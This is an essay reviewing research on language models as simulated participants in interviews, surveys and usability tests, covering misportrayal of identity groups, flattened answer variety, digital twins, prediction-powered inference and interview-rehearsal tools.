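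Situated knowledge is a fairly modest idea, since it implies that positions differ but not that any of them is better. Feminist standpoint theory goes further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, its supporters hold that marginalized groups are better placed to notice some things and ask some questions. The entry borrows an example from Terri Elliot, in which one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a great stack of stairs and no ramp. Members of a group have to earn a standpoint by recognizing their shared situation and struggling against it together.

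The case against simulated participants needs only the modest idea. If standpoint theory is also right, a researcher who simulates wheelchair users may lose questions that hardly anyone else would raise. But the theory doesn't automatically favour ordinary interviews, because a wheelchair user who answers a researcher's questions may not have been part of any collective struggle. Haraway also warned against romanticizing the views of less powerful people, and against appropriating those views while claiming to see from their position, which is close to what researchers ask a model to do with a persona prompt.

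A defender of simulation can reply that people can pass on what they know from experience. People who have never used a wheelchair learn about missing ramps from those who have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that men and women can each accept on testimony what the other knows from direct experience. A language model was trained on far more testimony than any researcher could read, which may be why the 19 researchers recognized so much in its answers.

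Testimony, though, comes from a particular person, so an interviewer can ask a driver how long they have been driving, compare their account with a manager's, and allow for any grudge. Elliot couldn't do this with an answer that combined the views of workers and managers. Better models may keep the two apart, but a simulated worker would still be a mixture of many workers. That matters little in a survey, where researchers average people's answers anyway, but it matters more in an interview, where the researcher wants to know how one person's circumstances and opinions fit together.

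Much of what a model learns about a group also comes from outsiders, and Lin notes that this may include the views of marginalized people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old stereotype of Black women in domestic service as faithful, obedient and devoted to the white families they worked for. A model that had learned about these women mainly from such accounts could answer fluently in the first person and still badly misrepresent them. Companies can make the imbalance worse when they filter training data. Kapania and colleagues cite a study of C4, a large collection of web text used to train language models. The study found that documents associated with Black and Hispanic authors were more likely than others to be missing.

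More writing by members of the group would help with this. Kapania and colleagues also suggest showing simulated answers to members of the community and revising or discarding the ones they reject. They warn that this takes time and can be upsetting. Laila called the model's attempt to relate experiences similar to her own "creepy and disingenuous".

Neither remedy gives a model information that nobody has written down. Henri interviewed occupational therapists who work with Alzheimer's patients. At first they gave the textbook answer, that they try not to separate people with dementia from people without it. By the fourth day they admitted that they had to separate them for many activities. Rida's participants became aware of some of their own routines and needs only by talking about them. A capable model might predict that therapists sometimes depart from best practice, since people in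 most jobs do, but a researcher would still have to ask a therapist whether the prediction was right.

### Practice, pilots and hate groups

Most of the 19 were uncomfortable with simulated data, and several said they would distrust a study based on it. They were more open to a few other uses but didn't agree on any of them.

One was teaching, since students could practise follow-up questions on a model, where mistakes do less harm than in a real study. Daria doubted that the skill would transfer, because she had to prompt the model three times before it gave her enough context. Jasmine worried that students would learn to skip building rapport and ignore body language. Experiments can check these predictions, and researchers have begun to study interview rehearsal. Lin describes a similar tool, PATIENT-Ψ, which simulates patients for trainee therapists. Its developers assessed it through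 the trainees' skills and confidence and through expert evaluations. Most of the objections about knowledge don't apply to such training, because nobody treats the conversation as evidence about real patients.

More of the researchers saw some value in piloting (trying out interview questions before the real study), especially when participants are hard to find. Lin also recommends this, to find confusing questions before paying for a large survey. Mario worried that the model's answers would fix a researcher's attention on topics that real participants would never have brought up. Kapania and colleagues want researchers to disclose any simulated pilots they run.

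Opinion was most divided on painful subjects. A simulation could spare people from reliving discrimination or trauma, and Lin thinks it can help when ethical or practical limits rule out human participants. But Lin also says text alone cannot meaningfully simulate the experience of trauma or pain. Nadia doubted a model could convey what refugees go through. Nikita thought researchers should work with members of the community and learn how to have difficult conversations.

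Nadia did see a use for simulated interviews with members of hate groups, whom she wouldn't feel safe meeting. A model could imitate them and help people develop defences against these groups online. The lack of consent seems less troubling here, but accuracy may be a bigger problem. Kapania and colleagues suspect that training a model to be polite and harmless makes its answers blander. People who prepared using those answers might not be ready for real extremists.

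## How simulated participants compare with real people

The 19 researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study judged GPT-4-turbo by impression. Other teams have asked people and models the same questions and measured how much their answers differed. Models are generally fairly good at finding the most common answer, but much worse at reproducing the range of answers or predicting which answer a particular person will give. How long these failures will last depends on whether they come from an old model, the persona prompt or the way companies train models.

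### Misportrayal and flattening

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people in the United States. They chose 16 identities based on race, gender, age or disability. For each one, they collected answers from people with that identity, from outsiders who tried to answer as a member would, and from models told to speak from that perspective. They measured whether a model's answers were closer in wording and meaning to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. With four models and six measures, each identity had 24 comparisons per question.

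One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The researchers call this misportrayal. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, responding as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

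The researchers' explanation fits the models' failure to represent white people as well as marginalized groups. Training text rarely records who wrote it. A phrase like "a white person" or "a blind person" tends to appear when someone is remarking on the group, and white people seldom remark on their own race. When the researchers replaced "Black man" with a typical name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of Black men, though not all the way, so part of the problem is the wording of the persona prompt. Names may work better because they often appear beside text that their owners wrote.

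The models also flattened nearly every group, portraying it as more uniform than it is. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually covered only three. Simulated non-binary people kept complaining that others ignored their pronouns, while one real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. Turning up the randomness didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

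The researchers attribute flattening to a training method that rewards likely text, and they expect newer models trained the same way to have the same problem. This explanation is only partly convincing. Training usually minimizes cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log q(x), where p(x) is how often a continuation x appears in the training text and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. Cross-entropy is smallest when q(x) equals p(x) for every x, so the method rewards a model for matching the variety in the training text. That text may still be less varied than the population, since many people write little or nothing online.

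Later training is a more likely cause, at least for the GPT models. Hämäläinen and colleagues also attributed the 151 mentions of *Journey* to OpenAI's tuning on human feedback. But one of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on data without the moralizing answers that such tuning encourages, and it was flat too. All four had some training beyond the first stage, so the experiment can't separate the causes. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores provide little evidence of how flat a current model would be.

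Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found no misportrayal in annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message was toxic, where neither people's answers nor the models' differed much between groups. They think models may be acceptable for some datasets that would cost too much to label by hand. But a 2025 test by Huaman Sun and colleagues, described in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found that models agreed more with white annotators than with Black or Asian ones on subjective judgements such as politeness. Telling a model which group to answer for did not reliably help.

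### Newer models as web users

*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used newer models to repeat 12 studies in which 3,431 people had clicked on a picture of a web page, app or diagram to show where they would go first to complete a task. All three authors work at UXtweak, which sells a user research platform and supplied the studies, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

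In the main version, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole sample and estimated how many people would click each element. In 71% of 45 tasks, the element it predicted would get the most clicks was the one people clicked most. The predicted pattern of clicks differed significantly from the human one in 53% of tasks, whereas a perfect simulation would differ in about 5% by chance.

| | People | GPT-4.1, whole sample at once | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, whole sample at once | GPT-4.1, one person at a time |
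|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different elements clicked per task (average) | 9.0 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| Spread of clicks (0 = all on one element, 1 = even) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

GPT-5.2 spread its clicks more widely but matched the human pattern no better. Detailed descriptions of the sample didn't improve the match either. When GPT-4.1 simulated one person at a time, almost every simulated person clicked the same element regardless of persona, and the pattern differed from the human one in 96% of tasks. An old model and sparse personas therefore can't fully explain the mismatch, although the test covered only two models from one company, neither with extra training for the task.

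A 71% match on the favourite might be good enough for a team choosing between two menus, but it is less useful for finding out where users go wrong, which is a main reason to run such a test. People clicked on labels that resembled the right one but meant something else, and the simulations missed many of these mistakes. The models also made stranger mistakes, such as when a task mentioned a family to set the scene and some simulated users praised the page as family-friendly, though nothing on it had to do with families.

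The same researchers found a different distortion in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, which covers 29 studies where 2,073 people chose between designs. GPT-4.1's votes differed significantly from people's in 44% of tasks and GPT-5.2's in 38%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 usually spread its votes more evenly than people did, so although simulations commonly show too little variety, they don't always.

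### Customers and viewers

AI developers also use simulated people to test customer-service agents. One model plays the customer, another plays the agent, and software checks whether the agent changed the order correctly. Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 shopping tasks, with about 40 people in most groups. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, played the agent in every conversation and the customer in the simulated ones.

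The researchers grouped the tasks into six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. At each level they calculated the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, then averaged the gaps. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

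Some of this error comes from the design. A task that failed in all five simulated runs may have failed by chance, so the agent would probably do better on it with anyone. But that affects both groups alike, so it can't explain why the error was much larger for one. The choice of tasks fixed the average simulated success rate at 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with the others, so a company relying on the simulation would have overestimated success with the second group by about eleven points.

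The simulated customer had no stated race or dialect, so a persona prompt did not cause this. The mistake was using one default customer to represent everyone. That customer was also unusually easy to serve. It used polite phrases in 39% of its turns, compared with 20% for people. When its conversations failed, the agent was more often at fault than in conversations with real customers, who misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them. Prompting the simulated customer to be less polite narrowed the gap for some groups, but a stronger model might make the problem worse. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, the agent's success on the full set of tasks rose from 67% to 76%, though Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training.

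For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues asked 673 American adults to rate how exciting, dramatic and novel they found short Instagram videos. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni predicted each person's ratings from the same videos and a profile of the person's demographic details and thrill-seeking score. Agreement between a person and their simulated counterpart was only 0.14 for both models, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement among the human viewers was also low, at 0.29.

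The models described the videos well, so video recognition was probably not the problem. Both wrongly predicted that younger people would give higher ratings, and both underestimated a real difference between women and men. To test how much the profiles mattered, the researchers shuffled them among the participants. Gemini's agreement fell to 0.02, but Qwen's only fell from 0.14 to 0.12, which means that Qwen's ratings depended little on the profiles. In a separate statistical model, adding the profiles to the videos explained only about 2.6 percentage points more of the variation in people's ratings. No language model can remove this limit on the persona method, because age, income and a personality score don't reveal much about how somebody will react to an air-fryer advertisement.

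Giving the models three worked examples raised agreement to 0.23 for Gemini and 0.19 for Qwen. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help, and it halved Gemini's score.

### The case for simulation

Defenders of simulation can fairly say that these tests gave the models very little information. A model given detailed information about a person, or trained on the results of earlier experiments, should do better than one given a line of demographics. Many social science questions are also about averages, and answering them doesn't require simulating each person accurately.

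There is good evidence in favor of simulating participants. Anthis and colleagues, who defended the method in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), collected 53 studies comparing models with human research subjects. Hullman, Broska and colleagues draw on that collection and newer work in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). In the largest test they describe, Cui and colleagues had models repeat 156 published experiments, and the best model reproduced the direction and significance of 81% of the main effects. In that test and another covering 70 survey experiments, the sizes of simulated and human effects were moderately to highly correlated. These results would be useful to a researcher who can afford to test only a few of many ideas.

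For the most ambitious simulation, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and had a language model answer as each person, based on their interview. Because people don't always give the same answers twice, the team asked everyone the same survey questions again two weeks later and divided each simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. The simulations scored 85% on this measure for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

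In a similar project, Twin-2K, Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of 2,058 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins predicted 71.7% of held-out answers correctly. The people themselves repeated their answers about 82% of the time, and adjusting for that inconsistency raises the twins' score to about 88%.

These impressive results suggest that simulations in other studies failed partly because their personas had too little detail. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, cite a direct comparison from Park's team, in which agents given interviews and surveys scored 86% and agents given only demographics scored 74%. The 74% score also shows how well a model can do on questions that most people of a certain age and background answer alike.

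Success on old studies may not carry over to new ones. Only one of the 53 studies in Anthis and colleagues' collection compared models' predictions with human predictions on new scenarios. In Cui and colleagues' test, some models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, so a significant result from a simulation is weak evidence of an effect in people. The share of effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

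Small errors can seriously distort results if they follow a pattern. Suppose a model predicts slightly too high donations for Democrats and slightly too low donations for Republicans. Its overall average could be correct even though its estimate of the difference between the parties is wrong. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate produced estimates off by about 30%. The error margins were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time but did so only about 40% of the time.

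Agreeing to an interview is different from agreeing to every question that someone might later put to an agent built from it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues had models answer questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, playing 1,387 of the people in Toubia's sample, who had answered hundreds of questions but not these. In an interview, those people could have refused to answer, as Sophia's gig worker in effect did. To keep that power over an agent, they would need to see each new question before a researcher put it to the agent, and be able to refuse it.

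### Adding simulated answers to a human sample

Researchers can also use simulated answers to stretch a human sample. Suppose 200 people rate a product at 4.2 out of seven on average, and a model that predicts the same 200 people's ratings gives 4.9. The model is 0.7 too high. If it predicts an average of 5.0 for another 5,000 people from the same population, the researcher subtracts 0.7 and reports 4.3. This method, prediction-powered inference, removes the model's average error as long as the 200 are a fair sample of that population. A refined version gives the predictions less weight when they are poor:

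estimate = λ × (average prediction for the new people) + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) for the sampled people

With λ at zero, the researcher ignores the model and uses only the human average.

How much the model helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its predictions and individual people's answers. With n people in the human sample and N further predictions, the method can cut the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N), which approaches ρ² as N grows. At that limit, the estimate is as precise as one from a human sample 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large without the model. In an experiment with two conditions, ρ has to measure how well the model predicts who will answer higher or lower than others in the same condition.

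In a blog post about the paper *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman writes that simulated answers have so far increased effective sample size by at most about 15%, even when they far outnumbered human ones. That figure comes from a handful of demonstrations, and larger gains are mathematically possible. A gain of 15% requires a ρ of about 0.36, and a model with a ρ of 0.71 would double the effective sample size.

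Current twins seem to be well short of that. Wang, Hunt and colleagues tested the Twin-2K predictions, which came from GPT-4.1-mini, on 12 behavioural experiments. The highest ρ was 0.26, which makes 1,000 people as informative as about 1,072. The median was 0.028, which adds the equivalent of less than one person per thousand. In an experiment on framing, where people respond differently to the same choice when it is worded differently, the twins reproduced the average effect quite well. However, their ρ was 0.003, so they gave almost no indication of which people the wording would affect.

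The researchers then tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on the questions about political parties, where knowing someone's party should help. The largest possible reduction in variance was still only 6.9%. Newer models generally came closer to the human averages but were not always better at telling individuals apart.

Hullman attributes this to noise in human behaviour, which limits how well any model can predict it. People barely agreed with each other on the video ratings, for example. Labels for text are usually more consistent, so annotation projects may gain more. In surveys and experiments, the method gets slightly more information from human participants but still needs nearly all of them.

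### Rehearsals and pilots

Simulated participants may be more useful before a study begins. The researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study disagreed about whether practising on a model would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 21 qualitative researchers in *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*. Their system, Rehearsim, suggests subgroups to interview, builds profiles from published research, and puts the researcher's questions to participants simulated by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researcher can ask follow-up questions and trace every theme in the results back to the answer it came from.

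Many of the researchers found gaps in their plans while using the system. One was studying why people use AI for some tasks and not others, and had intended to recruit only AI users until the system suggested including people who avoid AI. Another noticed that none of the simulated answers about badly behaved AI agents mentioned accountability, so they added a question about the designers' responsibility.

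The simulated participants were too cooperative, though. Nine of the 21 worried that the simulations made interviewing look easy. They gave full, articulate answers even to weak questions, which hid the weakness and left little to follow up. A researcher who interviews deaf and hard-of-hearing people found their language too advanced for practising the rephrasing that such interviews can require. Better prompts may fix some of this, but when the system told one simulated participant to be hesitant, it began every answer with "um".

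Knowing that the answers were artificial also changed how the researchers listened. One dismissed a surprising theme because it came from AI, though it might have been worth pursuing in a real interview. Another feared going into the field with "preset themes" in mind, much as Mario had predicted in the earlier study. The researchers' views of which parts of their plans had improved only partly matched the recorded changes. Everyone used Rehearsim, so there was no comparison group, and an hour or two of rethinking might have produced some of the changes without it. The sessions also ended before anyone tried the new questions on real people.

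*UnexpectedParrots* uses simulated participants more modestly, to test draft surveys. It gives a draft to 50 of them and searches their reasoning for different readings of the same question. One draft asked how often people had come across AI-made content in the past month. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognize it, and others answered "often" because they thought they could, so the question mixed up exposure with the ability to recognize it. The answers don't have to match real people's for this to be useful, because a researcher can see the flaw once it's pointed out. In the developers' comparison, the simulations produced more new and better criticisms than pilots with people, at a similar or lower cost.
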